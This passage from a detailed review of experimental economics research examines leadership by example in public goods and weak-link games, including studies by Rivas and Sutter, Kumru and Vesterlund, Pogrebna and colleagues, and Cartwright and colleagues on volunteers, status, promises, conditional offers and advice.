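None of the free riders led in the first round, but when they led later, they did not give significantly less than conditional cooperators, once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Some were probably trying to get the others to contribute. With four players and q = 0.5, a leader breaks even if each follower gives one third of a token more for each token the leader gives. A selfish person may therefore volunteer and give a lot, so neither proves that the leader is generous.

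Leaders gave 12.8 tokens on average and followers 7.2. In the nine rounds without a leader, the average was only 1.4. Préget and colleagues conclude that the absence of a volunteer ruins cooperation, but cooperation may have broken down before people stopped volunteering. Eight of the nine leaderless rounds were in round 14 or later, when giving had already declined, and three were in the final round. The experiment shows who volunteers, but it can't measure how much volunteering helps because it had no imposed leaders and no leaderless control.

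### Why followers may respond less to a volunteer

Arbak and Villeval also included rounds in which the computer picked the leader at random. Voluntary leaders gave 12.0 tokens on average, and imposed leaders gave 9.7. Followers gave similar amounts in both cases, 5.5 tokens with a voluntary leader and 5.0 with an imposed one, even though voluntary leaders set a stronger example.

Arbak and Villeval attribute this to the makeup of the followers. If the most cooperative member volunteers to lead, the followers are less cooperative on average than if the leader is chosen at random, because a random choice often leaves that member among the followers. The large contributions of rejected volunteers fit this explanation.

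Followers in Jena may have given so much more to volunteers because their groups stayed together. A generous start could then raise contributions for many rounds, while participants in Lyon met new people every time. This explanation is likelier than Arbak and Villeval's suggestion that groups in Jena could have several leaders at once, which doesn't match Rivas and Sutter's own description. They write that as soon as one member had gone first, the others had to contribute simultaneously.

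### Waiting for somebody else to go first

Even when a group needs a leader, each member may prefer that someone else take the role. Economists study such situations as timing games, in which players choose when to act as well as what to do. The table shows average earnings, in tokens, in three of the experiments. The first two rows are calculated from contributions and the payoff rules.

| | Leader earns | Each follower earns | Each member earns when nobody leads |
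|---|---|---|---|
| Rivas and Sutter, voluntary leaders | 32.1 | 35.2 | 31.0 |
| Préget and colleagues | 24.4 | 30.0 | 21.4 |
| Arbak and Villeval, voluntary leaders | 19.5 | 25.8 | 20.8 |

In the first two rows, leading is better than having no leader, but following is better still. The figures for groups without a leader come from the control groups in Jena and from rounds without a volunteer in the other two experiments.

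Suppose four selfish players face the payoffs in the first row, rounded to 32, 35 and 31. Each waits until the last second and then decides whether to volunteer without knowing what the others will do. If several volunteer, chance decides who leads. A player who volunteers gains 1 if nobody else would have, but loses 3 if they end up leading when somebody else would have done it. If each player volunteers with probability p, the expected gain and loss are equal when

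(1 − p)³ = 3 × [1.5p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) + 0.25p³].

The solution is a p of about 0.16, so roughly half of all groups have no leader. With two players and the same payoffs, p would be 0.4 and only 36 percent of pairs would have no leader, because each player relies less on the others when there are fewer of them.

Real players were much more willing to go first. Groups in Jena had a leader in 97 percent of the first 16 rounds, and groups in Montpellier had one in 95.5 percent of rounds. Leaders in Montpellier took less than 10 of the 60 seconds to volunteer on average, so players did little waiting for someone else to lead.

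In Lyon, however, more than 40 percent of groups had no volunteer. Leaders earned less on average than members of groups without a leader, so the typical volunteer could not have been leading for the money. By a rough calculation, members gave an average of 5.2 tokens when leading was voluntary, counting the groups without a leader, and 6.6 when the computer always appointed one. As in *After You*, imposing a leader worked better overall because no group went without one. This advantage was small in Jena, where volunteers were almost always available.

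*After You* avoided most of the waiting problem because only one player had the information needed to lead. Potters and colleagues note that if several donors know a charity's value, each would rather have another give first and convince the rest. They suggest this may be why campaigns usually have only one or a few lead donors.

In Varian's theory, a selfish player wants to go first so they can give little. Nosenzo and Sefton let participants go first and, according to Arbak and Villeval, found that most delayed their contributions. The chance to go first did not necessarily make free riding worse.

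### Paying people to lead

One way to get more volunteers is to pay them. If a leader earns 32 tokens and a follower 35, a payment of 3 tokens removes the financial reason to wait. A larger payment makes leading attractive even to people who don't intend to set a good example.

*Leadership and Incentives* (Cappelen, Reme and colleagues, 2016) compared a leaderless control with three treatments in which participants could volunteer to lead for no pay, moderate pay or higher pay. Moderate pay raised average contributions above both the unpaid treatment and the control, but higher pay was harmful. In the 2014 working paper of the same name, contributions under moderate pay were 63 percent higher than with unpaid leaders and more than 90 percent higher than with no leader. These figures imply that unpaid volunteers raised giving by about 17 percent or somewhat more, far less than the 56 percent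 in Jena.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that high pay did harm partly by attracting more free riders to the role. They argue that it also weakened leaders' influence on the others, which they call social crowding-out. When a well-paid leader contributes, followers may see the contribution as part of a paid job rather than a sacrifice. A survey found the same crowding-out in the general population, so the harm is less likely to have come only from worse leaders.

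## Which leaders are followed: character, status and resources

Even without pay, some leaders raise average contributions by giving more themselves, while others give no more than anybody else but get more people to copy them. To tell these effects apart, we have to compare how followers respond to leaders who gave the same amount.

### Cooperative leaders and optimistic leaders

A leader may give a lot because they care about the group or because they expect the followers to give a lot too. These motives are hard to separate because people tend to assume that others are like themselves, as in the Zurich prisoner's dilemma. Psychologists call this tendency the false consensus effect.

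Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) found in *Who Makes a Good Leader?* that groups did best when a cooperative person led them. Optimism was only part of the reason. Cooperative leaders expected more from their followers than uncooperative leaders did, but they also gave more than uncooperative leaders with similar expectations.

This is evidence about who sets a better example. It doesn't show that followers respond more strongly to 10 tokens from a cooperative leader than to the same amount from a selfish leader who hopes for a return.

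The leader's motive matters more when followers give less than the leader expected. In the game with four players and q = 0.4, suppose a leader learns that each follower adds only 0.4 tokens for each token the leader gives. The leader then loses 0.12 tokens per token given, and a leader who gave only for the money should stop. But each of the three followers gains 0.48 tokens, so a leader who values a follower's token at one twelfth of their own would find that the followers' gains exactly offset the loss.

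### Who takes the initiative

In a public goods game, everybody can see what a good example would be. Bruttel and Fischbacher (2010), in *Taking the initiative. What motivates leaders?*, wanted to know who leads when a good example is less obvious and the rules don't assign a leader. They had 96 students in Konstanz, in 12 groups of eight, play a game that resembles a price war. In each of 30 rounds, the computer paired the members of each group at random, and each player chose a number from 2 to 100. The player with the lower number earned that many points and the other earned nothing. If they tied, each earned half the number. Everybody then saw all eight numbers chosen in their group.

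Two players who both chose 100 earned 50 each, but either could have earned 99 by choosing 99. Players therefore undercut each other, and the numbers usually fell until someone jumped to a very high number, often 100. That player could expect to earn nothing that round, but many of the others then raised their numbers too.

Bruttel and Fischbacher counted a player as a leader for opening with 100, or for later jumping by more than 30 points to a number above everyone's previous choice. Thirty-nine students led, 16 of them as the first in their group. Those 16 earned 524 points on average, later leaders 576 and everybody else 643. The early leaders therefore earned about four euros less than non-leaders, but leading may not have been a mistake, because the numbers might have stayed low if nobody had led.

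The students also earned money for predicting the others' numbers. If anything, leaders slightly underestimated the response to their jump. They had usually watched the whole group for several rounds by then, which may have kept their expectations realistic. They did underestimate the chance that somebody else would lead in the same round, which gave them less reason to wait.

Early leaders differed most clearly from the other students in their concern for the combined payoff. Before the main game, all students made three choices between an equal split of 2 each and an option that gave themselves 1 and the other person 4, 5 or 6. On average, early leaders chose the larger combined payoff almost two times out of three, while the other students chose it less than once.

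Leaders also seemed to like attention. Players could pay 10 points to show their seat number next to their choice. Leaders did this in about 16 percent of the rounds in which they led, and non-leaders less than 1 percent of the time. Some leaders may have paid only to make the high number more noticeable, though.

Leaders scored higher on a short test of whether people stop to think before answering, although the difference was only weakly significant. Three quarters of the early leaders were men, compared with 37 percent of the non-leaders, and the test scores largely accounted for this gap. Thinking ahead probably matters more in this game than in a public goods game, because a player has to work out that jumping to 100 might help.

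The evidence on personality is less consistent. The 2010 paper found no link between leading and an internal locus of control, the belief that one's own actions determine what happens. The published version, *Taking the initiative. What characterizes leaders?* (2013), reports that leaders held this belief more than others did and were more patient. It also found that students who led in the game tended to take the initiative in real life. Neither version found a link between leading and attitudes to risk.

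### Giving some players higher status

Fundraisers often approach a community's most respected people first. Kumru and Vesterlund (2010), in *The Effect of Status on Charitable Giving*, tested whether this works because people like to give to the same cause as someone of higher status. They created the status difference themselves, because groups that already differ in status, such as rich and poor donors or men and women, may also differ in generosity.

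The experimenters gave 96 participants in Pittsburgh a trivia quiz and told them that the results would decide their group. Only the last question, about the university's research funding, actually counted. In half the sessions the people with the largest answers joined the "star group," and in the other half those with the smallest did, so membership had little to do with ability. The experimenters called the star group to the front, gave them ribbons and shiny black folders with gold stars, and had the room applaud them. The others received plain yellow folders and sat at the back.

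Each participant then played 12 rounds of the two-player public goods game, with q = 0.75 and a dollar to keep or give. Every pair had one star and one non-star, and partners changed from round to round. Stars went first in four sessions and second in the other four.

Kumru and Vesterlund's model adds one term to the players' earnings. If both give, the lower-status player gains a benefit d from the association and the higher-status player loses d. A lower-status follower sacrifices 25 cents by copying a contribution, and so copies it if d is above 0.25. The higher-status leader earns 1.50 minus d if both give and 1 if both keep, and so gives if d is below 0.50. For any q, both players give if

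1 − q < d < 2q − 1.

If the lower-status player goes first, the higher-status player would lose both the 25 cents and d by copying, so each player keeps their dollar.

| | Star goes first | Star goes second |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders giving | 55% | 33% |
| Followers giving after a contribution | 45% | 30% |
| Followers giving after the leader kept | 6% | 5% |
| Average contributions per pair (maximum 2) | 0.83 | 0.46 |
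| Leader earns over 12 rounds | $12.80 | $12.20 |
| Follower earns over 12 rounds | $16.10 | $14.60 |

Total giving was 80 percent higher when stars went first. The first two rows of the table show how often leaders gave and how often followers copied them. The evidence for a difference is stronger for leaders' giving, because star leaders gave more often in every session than non-star leaders did in any session. The difference in copying is only weakly significant, with a one-sided p-value of 0.08.

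We estimate that about 0.08 dollars a round of the rise, a little under a quarter of the total, came directly from followers copying star leaders more. If followers had responded to star leaders as they did to non-stars, they would have given about 0.19 dollars a round instead of 0.27. The rest of the rise came from leaders giving more often, which also gave followers more contributions to copy. But leaders may have given more because they expected to be copied, in which case status also contributed indirectly.

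The extra copying changed the leaders' incentives. A star's contribution made the follower 39 percentage points more likely to give, compared with 25 for a non-star's. A leader breaks even at 33 points, so giving earned a star about 4 cents more than keeping and cost a non-star about 6 cents. But stars earned more as followers ($14.60) than as leaders ($12.80), so a high-status donor with only one potential follower may prefer to wait. Kumru and Vesterlund point out that leading becomes more attractive with more followers to influence.

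It's less clear why followers copied stars more often. They may have thought the stars understood the game better, since the quiz supposedly measured knowledge. Kumru and Vesterlund reply that followers would then also have copied stars more often when they kept their dollar, but followers gave equally rarely after a star or a non-star had kept. That is weak evidence, because almost nobody gives after a leader has kept, so the rate had little room to fall. Their better argument is that the game is so simple that a good quiz score is little indication of who understands it.

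The two treatments also changed the status of both players, so people may copy stars, or people without stars may be readier to copy anyone. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would also have to pair stars with stars and non-stars with non-stars. The closest substitute is the experiment by Potters and colleagues, where players without assigned status followed 33 percent of contributions when both knew that q was 0.75. Star followers copied non-stars at about the same rate, so low status doesn't seem to have made leaders less influential than ordinary participants.

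Eckel, Fatas and Wilson (2010), in *Cooperation and Status in Organizations*, came closer to holding the leader's position constant. They put four people in a network where a central player could see the three others and be seen by them. This visibility was all that made the central player a leader. The position went to the highest scorer on a trivia quiz in one treatment (high status) and to the lowest scorer in the other. The other players paid more attention to high-status central players and copied them more systematically.

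This result is more direct evidence about whose example people copy. But high and low scorers did differ in what they knew, so followers had a better reason than in the Pittsburgh experiment to treat the central player as competent. Eckel and colleagues also let some groups punish members and found punishment least effective when the central player had high status.

### Unequal resources and a shared identity

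Wealthy leaders can give more, but followers may find their gifts harder to interpret. In *Leading by Example in a Public Goods Experiment with Heterogeneity and Incomplete Information*, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden (2007) gave group members different numbers of tokens. A leader still raised average contributions, but by less than when everyone started with the same number. According to the 2005 working paper of the same name, leadership had almost no effect when members did not know how the tokens were distributed.

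A likely reason is that followers judge a contribution by how much of the leader's endowment it takes. Ten tokens is everything for a leader who started with 10, but a quarter of the endowment for one who started with 40. Followers who don't know the leader's endowment can't tell whether the leader is generous. Even followers who do know it may disagree about how to match the contribution. A follower with 20 tokens could match the amount by giving 10, or match the share by giving 20 if the leader started with 10 and 5 if the leader started with 40.

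Leaders can also differ in how much they gain from the project. With four players, a leader whose own q is 0.6 breaks even if each follower adds 0.22 tokens for each token the leader gives. A leader whose q is 0.3 needs 0.78. The first leader has a much better reason to set a good example, but followers may be less impressed because that leader loses only 0.4 on each token instead of 0.7. Yu and Kocher gave members different returns with greenhouse gas emissions in mind, since some countries gain more than others from cutting emissions. The small effects of leadership in their experiment suggest that giving some members more to gain is not enough to make leading by example work well. However, the average effect could be small because some leaders set better examples but their followers responded less.

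Followers may also care whether the leader shares their group identity. Drouvelis and Nosenzo (2013), in *Group identity and leading-by-example*, studied groups of one leader and two followers. When the experimenters gave all three the same identity, average contributions were more than 30 percent higher than in groups given no identity. They found no effect when only one follower shared the leader's identity, or when the two followers shared an identity different from the leader's.

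If people just copied leaders from their own group, having one follower who shared the leader's identity should have raised contributions somewhat. A follower who trusts the leader may still hold back if the other follower is an outsider. This would fit Gächter and Renner's finding in Erfurt that followers gave according to what they expected from each other. But the averages combine the leader's contribution with the followers', so a shared identity may also have made leaders more generous.

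### Elected leaders in Bolivian villages

Most of these participants were students, and a gold star held for an afternoon is a weak substitute for real standing in a community. *Leadership and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Jack and Recalde, 2015) describes a field experiment on donations for environmental education books in 52 rural Bolivian communities. The leaders were elected local authorities in some cases and randomly chosen residents in others.

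Both the authorities and other residents gave more when they led than when they gave in private, so people don't need a public office to set a better example when others are watching. Followers gave more after a large gift, but this may partly reflect differences between villages. Leaders chose the size of their own gifts, and an official who gives a lot may live in a village where people care more about the school.

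According to J-PAL's *Local Leadership and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods in Bolivia*, large gifts from randomly chosen leaders raised contributions only among uninformed followers. Signaling theory predicts this if people treat a neighbor's gift as evidence that the project is worthwhile. Random leaders also had more influence when they resembled the authorities in gender, education, wealth, attendance at community meetings and trust in NGOs. Some of an official's influence may therefore come from being the kind of person villagers elect rather than from the office itself.

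J-PAL concludes that authorities can lead by example even when they can't monitor or punish anyone. The Bolivian authorities had no such powers in the experiment, whereas leaders in Jena could exclude followers. But villagers have to deal with their officials after the researchers leave, and some may have given to stay on good terms with them, a reason anonymous students don't have. The Bolivian results are therefore better evidence of how much influence real leaders have than of why people follow them.

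## Leading by words, by promises and by deeds

Outside the laboratory, leaders usually talk as well as act. A government may announce an emissions target years before it makes any cuts, or offer to cut more if other governments do the same. Talking requires less sacrifice than contributing, and a leader can break a promise after others have acted on it. The experiments only partly support the prediction that followers will therefore respond much more to deeds than to words.

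### Announcing a contribution or making it

*Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011) compared leading by words with leading by deeds, using 72 participants in Berlin. Groups of three stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, the computer chose a leader at random, and each member received €10 and gave either all of it or nothing, with q equal to two thirds. In one treatment, the leader gave first. In another, the leader announced whether they planned to give, and then all three members chose at the same time. The leader could break the announcement, but everybody saw at the end of the round what the leader had done.

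The control group's earnings below are calculated from the payoff rule.

| | Leaderless control | Leader gives first | Leader announces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average given, rounds 1–6 | €6.11 | €6.53 | €6.53 |
| Average given, rounds 7–14 | €2.60 | €5.47 | €7.03 |
| Average given, rounds 15–20 | €1.52 | €5.21 | €4.86 |
| Average given, all rounds | €3.33 | €5.71 | €6.23 |
| Leader gives | – | €5.13 | €4.25 |
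| Each follower gives | – | €6.00 | €7.21 |
| Leader earns | €13.33 (every member) | €16.33 | €18.21 |
| Each follower earns | €13.33 (every member) | €15.45 | €15.23 |

Contributions began at about the same level in all three treatments. Both kinds of leader slowed the usual decline, and leading by announcement worked at least as well as leading by contribution.

Leaders who made announcements also avoided the leader's curse. They earned about €3 more than their followers, because they often didn't do what they had said. The averages imply that leaders announced a contribution in 129 of 160 rounds and broke their word in 62 of those, or nearly half. Breaking it saved a leader €3.33 in that round, whatever the followers did.

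Followers gave more after an announcement than after a real contribution, partly because they saw good news more often. Leaders promised to give in 81 percent of rounds but actually gave first in only 51 percent. If good news of either kind raised a follower's chance of giving by about 40 percentage points, this difference alone would account for the extra €1.21 from each follower. So the experiment may show only that people promise more readily than they give, and it doesn't show that a promise persuades people better than a contribution.

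Members were less likely to give in the round after a leader broke a promise, even though the role of leader usually passed to somebody else. Followers also gave more when the leader had kept past promises. Pogrebna and colleagues conclude that a broken promise damages trust in later leaders as well as in the person who broke it.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. Each treatment had only eight groups, and the tests appear to count every round of every group as a separate observation, although a group's behavior in one round affects the next. The gains over the control are large enough to take seriously, but the difference of about 50 cents between announcing and giving first could easily be chance.

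An experiment in Magdeburg had a different result. Leaders who contributed first raised cooperation significantly, while leaders who made a non-binding pledge had only a small effect. When participants could choose how to lead, few chose to give first, and most either made a pledge or preferred not to lead. Those who did give first by choice were especially cooperative. But participants who had to give first also raised their contributions, so the good results didn't come only from who took the role.

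### One message before the first round

Followers who hear an announcement of this kind learn only what one person plans to do. In *Leading by words*, Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2012) let the leader write anything except threats, offers of side payments and identifying information. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, with 25 tokens per member and q = 0.4. A randomly chosen member, the communicator, had up to four minutes to write a message to the other three. All four then contributed at the same time.

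| | No messages | One message before round 1 | A message before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Average tokens given | 12.3 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Groups giving everything in all of rounds 1–9 | – | 10 | 10 |

This is a very large effect. With the same group size, endowment and q, the Jena leaders who could exclude followers got an average of 20.8 tokens over 16 rounds, so one short message seems to have worked about as well as the power to exclude. The comparison is rough, because the Jena game was longer and had different participants. Sending more messages made no significant difference.

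After each round, the screen listed the four contributions from highest to lowest without showing who had made them. If one member had given little, the followers couldn't tell whether it was the communicator, so they weren't copying a visible example.

Messages also raised contributions in a version with a single round and only eight groups in each treatment. The average contribution was 6.9 tokens without a message and 14.6 with one, so the hope of future cooperation can't explain the whole effect either. But 14.6 is well below the level in the repeated game, which shows that messages are less powerful when people meet only once. In the repeated game, too, most groups that had been giving everything stopped doing so in the last round.

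### What the messages contained

Koukoumelis and colleagues had three assistants sort the messages by the arguments in them. The table shows how many of the first messages contained each argument.

| | One message only | First of several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests how much to give | 94% | 94% |
| Suggests giving everything | 83% | 78% |
| Says that all members need to go along | 94% | 94% |
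| Calculates what members would earn | 78% | 67% |
| Appeals to team spirit | 44% | 28% |
| Appeals to fairness | 22% | 17% |
| Promises a contribution of a certain size | 0% | 11% |

The communicators hardly ever made promises. They typically asked everyone to give everything, explained that each person would then earn 40 tokens instead of 25, and said that the plan depended on everyone taking part. In the treatment with a single message, every group that gave everything for the first nine rounds had received a message with all three elements. Groups that cooperated less had usually received a message that left out either the request to give everything or the earnings calculation.

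This fits the evidence from Erfurt that followers' expectations of each other matter. A message that all followers read at the same time, and that asks them all for the same amount, gives each one a reason to expect the others to contribute. Conditional cooperators may therefore need a shared plan more than proof of the leader's generosity.

The evidence on particular arguments is only suggestive, because the communicators chose their own words. Someone who works out the earnings and explains them clearly may also be more cooperative, in which case their own contribution would raise the group's average. There were also exceptions. One group received all the elements but gave everything only in rounds 2 to 6, while another gave everything for eight rounds without having seen a calculation. Appeals to fairness were too rare to judge. In one group where contributions had fallen short, such an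 appeal failed to stabilize them. In another, a communicator's warning about the consequences of low contributions prevented free riding until the last round. To find out which arguments matter, an experimenter would have to write the messages and assign them at random.

Announcing a number without giving reasons may have much less effect. Pogrebna and colleagues report that Bochet, Page and Putterman let all members of a group communicate before contributing. Talking face to face and chatting by computer both raised earnings, but exchanging numbers had no effect on contributions. The leaders in Berlin could also send only a number, but their announcements did have an effect. These may have been more informative because each came from one person whose record the others could follow.

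Deeds still mattered in the groups that received messages. In one group, the communicator gave less in the first round than they had recommended. The group recovered and gave everything for three rounds. Contributions then fell dramatically after the communicator tried to free ride again, even though the other members could see only that somebody had given little.

### Offers that depend on what followers do

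A leader can also make a conditional offer, such as "I will give this much if you do." A binding offer can change what a selfish follower should do, which neither an example nor a recommendation can do in the standard game.

Suppose a leader with 25 tokens commits to giving all of them if each of three followers gives at least g tokens, and to giving nothing otherwise. With q = 0.4, the leader's 25 tokens are worth 10 to every member. A follower loses 0.6 on each token they give. If the other two followers are meeting the condition, the third gains by meeting it too as long as

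0.6 × g ≤ 10, or equivalently g ≤ 16.7.

The leader earns 10 + 1.2 × g if everybody accepts and 25 if nobody gives anything, so the leader gains if g is above 12.5, which is the usual break-even matching rate of one half. An offer that asks for 15 tokens therefore makes even a group of selfish players better off. The leader earns 28 and each follower earns 38, compared with 37 for a follower who keeps everything and causes the offer to fail.

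Without a binding commitment, the offer fails. Once the followers have given 15 each, a leader who keeps the 25 tokens earns 43 instead of 28. Selfish followers would foresee this and give nothing.

Even a binding offer may fail, because followers can doubt each other. If one of the three keeps everything, the other two have contributed for nothing. The table uses the same endowment and q to show what happens under each form of leadership when somebody lets the others down.

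| | Leader earns | Followers who gave earn | Followers who kept earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader gives 25 first and nobody follows | 10 | – | 35 |
| Leader promises 25 but keeps it after all three followers give 25 | 55 | 30 | – |
| Binding offer fails because only two followers give 15 | 37 | 22 | 37 |

A leader who gives first bears the risk that the followers won't give, whereas a binding conditional offer protects the leader but exposes the followers to the risk that one of them defects. A follower who expects both others to keep their tokens should keep theirs too, so the offer can fail even if everyone would gain from accepting it.

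Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018), in *Climate leadership by conditional commitments*, tested conditional offers in a game with one leader and three followers. They had in mind the Paris climate agreement, which lets governments set their own targets and make part of a target conditional. They found that an offer could raise contributions if followers had reason to believe it and carrying it out made a substantial difference to their earnings. Both conditions follow from the calculation above, since a selfish follower gains nothing from a promise the leader won't keep or from one too small to cover the cost of meeting its condition.

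They also found that credibility and the size of the benefit had significant effects only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. A follower who cared only about money would accept a profitable offer however much the leader made from it, so many followers apparently cared how the gains were divided, as the inequality-aversion model would suggest.

This experiment shows when conditional offers work better or worse, but not whether a leader should make one or simply give first. Hovi's *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment* sets out a direct comparison. Groups of four play 16 rounds and risk losing their savings if they miss a joint target. In one treatment, the leader gives first. In another, the leader commits to a higher contribution if the followers give at least half of their endowments on average, and to a lower one if they don't.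 A computer carries out the commitment, so the leader can't go back on it. A further treatment ties the commitment to the lowest follower contribution instead of the average, so a generous follower can no longer make up for a free rider, but a single follower can make the offer fail.

Conditional offers may also do less to inspire people outside the bargain. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023) ran survey experiments in ten countries with large emissions and found that only unconditional pledges raised support for climate ambition in other countries. The experiments measured public support rather than contributions, but governments may need that support before they can accept an offer.

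### When followers have reason to distrust words

In most of these experiments, followers knew what the project was worth and were unsure only about what other people would do. As Hermalin argued, words should work less well when the leader knows something the followers don't and gains by misleading them.

Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, tested leading by words alone. Five investors each had 7 units to keep or invest. Those who invested earned the number of people investing plus the project's quality, a whole number from 0 to 5. An advisor received an imperfect estimate of the quality and recommended either investing or not investing. The advisor earned 10 if everyone invested and 2 if anyone didn't, except at a quality of 0, when the advisor earned 10 only if nobody invested.

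At a quality of 1, the advisor wanted everyone to invest, although each investor would then end up with 6 instead of 7. At a quality of 2, investors could only break even. Selfish investors might still follow an advisor who recommended investing whenever the quality was above 0. If the estimates were perfect, the average quality after such a recommendation would be 3, and investors would earn 8 on average if everyone followed it.

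Most advisors were more careful than that. Over 20 rounds with the same investors, they usually didn't recommend investing when it was certain to hurt the investors, and they often held back when investors could gain only if nearly all of them took part. This restraint helped, because investors followed recommendations more often when advisors made fewer of them. Advice that turned out badly made later advice less effective. Cooper and colleagues also programmed some advisors to recommend investing whenever their estimate was above 0. Investors earned less with these automated advisors than with human ones, and the automated advisors earned no more than the humans did.

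So words can remain believable even when the leader has private information and a reason to mislead. The advisors had reputations to protect, and the investors learned the true quality after every round. When advisors moved to new groups that knew their history, investors were less likely to follow those who had given more bad advice. A leader who meets the followers only once, or whose claims they can never check, has much less reason to be honest.

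Advisors influenced investors even without private information. When Cooper and colleagues gave investors the same estimate as the advisor, investors still responded strongly to the recommendation, apparently because it helped them predict what the others would do.

None of these advisors could invest their own money, so we don't know how much more persuasive a costly act would have been. The experiment by Potters and colleagues doesn't answer this question either, because its leaders couldn't send messages. A direct test would give leaders the same private information and the same reason to mislead, then let some of them speak, some contribute first and some do both.

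## Moving first when the weakest contribution sets the result

In the public goods game only the total counts, so a generous member can make up for one who gives nothing. In a weak-link game, the lowest contribution in the group sets the result for everyone. In 1983 the economist Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each citizen builds the stretch of dike on their own land. If the weakest stretch breaks, the whole island floods, however strong the others are. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt, 2013) starts from this story.

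In the standard version, each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7, which we can think of as effort, and

earnings = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice).

The table shows some of the possible earnings.

| Own choice | Lowest choice is 1 | Lowest is 3 | Lowest is 5 | Lowest is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.10 | – |
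| 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.30 |

Suppose everybody chooses 4 and earns 1.00. A player who goes up to 5 pays 0.10 more and gains nothing, because the lowest choice is still 4. A player who goes down to 3 saves 0.10 but loses 0.20, because the lowest choice falls too. So nobody gains by changing alone. The same is true at each of the seven numbers, so all seven are equilibria, and everybody prefers the one at 7.

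A selfish player who expects the others to choose 7 will also choose 7, so free riding is not the problem. The difficulty is that the player has to trust all of them. Choosing 7 earns 1.30 if everybody else does the same and only 0.10 if anyone chooses 1, while choosing 1 earns 0.70 for certain. If people choose only 1 or 7, then 7 is worth the risk when there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others choose it. In a pair, the player has to be 50 percent sure of one person. In a group of four, the player has to be 79 percent sure of each of the others, and in a group of 15, 95 percent sure.

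### The collapse in large groups

The best-known test is in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that groups of 14 to 16 students played this game for ten rounds, usually learning only the group's lowest choice after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but by the tenth round 72 percent were choosing 1.

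The experimenters then made effort free, so that choosing 7 could no longer lose anybody money. In the first round 84 percent chose 7, and by the fifth 96 percent did. When effort became costly again, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds. The students evidently understood that 7 was the best outcome, but a period of high effort was not enough to keep them choosing it. That period may have reassured them less than it seems, because they saw only the lowest choice in their group, and even when 96 percent choose 7, a group of 15 will often contain somebody who doesn't.

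### What a visible first choice should do

With two players, going first solves the problem. A follower who sees the leader choose 7 earns the most by choosing 7 too, so a leader who foresees this also chooses 7. This works even if both players are entirely selfish, whereas in the standard public goods game a selfish follower would still give nothing.

When several followers choose at the same time, theory gives less reason to expect them to match the leader. If the leader chooses 7, a follower should match it if the other followers are likely to, but it is still an equilibrium for all the followers to choose 1. Cartwright and colleagues suggest the leader can help in two ways, by giving everyone the same number to aim at and by leaving each follower with one fewer person whose choice is uncertain. In a group of four, a follower has to be 71 percent sure that each of the two other followers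 will match, instead of 79 percent sure of each of three people if all four chose at once, though the leader still depends on all three followers.

### Leaders in groups of four

Cartwright and colleagues tested this with 108 participants at the University of Kent. Ninety-six of them played in groups of four. They played ten rounds without a leader, ten with a leader picked at random every round, and ten with a volunteer leader, who was whoever chose first. They joined a new group for each set of ten rounds, and the order of the sets varied. The other 12 played in groups of three with no leader. After each round, players learned only their earnings and the lowest choice.

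The groups of three are a useful comparison because each member is unsure what two others will do, just like a follower in a group of four who has seen the leader's choice. If leaders helped only by removing doubt about one person's contribution, followers should behave like members of the groups of three.

In the table, the average lowest choice is worked out from players' average choices and earnings.

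| | Three players, no leader | Four players, no leader | Four players, imposed leader | Four players, volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lowest choice | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Average earnings, all rounds | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Average earnings, round 10 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Groups whose lowest choice was 1 in all ten rounds | 0 of 12 | 10 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

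Leaders helped, but the groups' choices stayed far from 7 and their earnings far from 1.30. In the first round, choices were about the same with and without a leader. After that, the lowest choice rose by roughly 0.1 per round in groups with leaders, while effort declined in the leaderless groups of four.

On average, followers chose only about half a point less than their leader. When the leader chose 7, followers averaged 5.5, compared with 4.2 in the leaderless groups of three, so the example did more than remove uncertainty about one member's choice.

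But the lowest choice in the group determines the result, not the average follower's choice. Leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 when the role was imposed on them and 0.82 when they had volunteered, which implies that the lowest choice in their groups averaged about 3.7 and 4.6, respectively. A leader who chooses 7 needs the lowest choice to be at least 4 to match the 0.70 that choosing 1 guarantees.

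Cartwright and colleagues blame the leaders more than the followers for the modest results, because leaders chose 7 in only about a third of rounds and chose 1 in about a quarter. That seems a little harsh, since choosing 7 earned about 0.73 on average across both kinds of leader, hardly more than the 0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. A high choice could also help the group later, but the next leader was often somebody else, who might choose 1.

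The best evidence for leading comes from groups whose lowest choice had been 1 at some point. Among roughly two dozen such groups without leaders, none later raised its lowest choice to 5 or above. Among the 37 with leaders, 12 did, and in all 12 a leader had chosen 6 or 7. So a leader's example can help a group recover, although two thirds of the groups with leaders didn't get that far.

Volunteers did not do significantly better than imposed leaders, unlike in the Jena public goods experiment. People who believe an example will influence others may still prefer to let someone else set it, since a follower takes less risk. A player who intends to choose 1 loses nothing by going first, because choosing 1 earns 0.70 whatever the others choose.

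A leader who stays in place may do better. Cartwright and colleagues mention unfinished work by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch, who gave groups of ten a permanent leader, the member with the best score on a test. Effort started high in these groups. It stayed high if everybody could see the lowest choice from earlier rounds, and declined if they couldn't. Sustained high effort would be a striking success for a group of ten, but the leaders were both permanent and selected for ability, so we can't tell which mattered.

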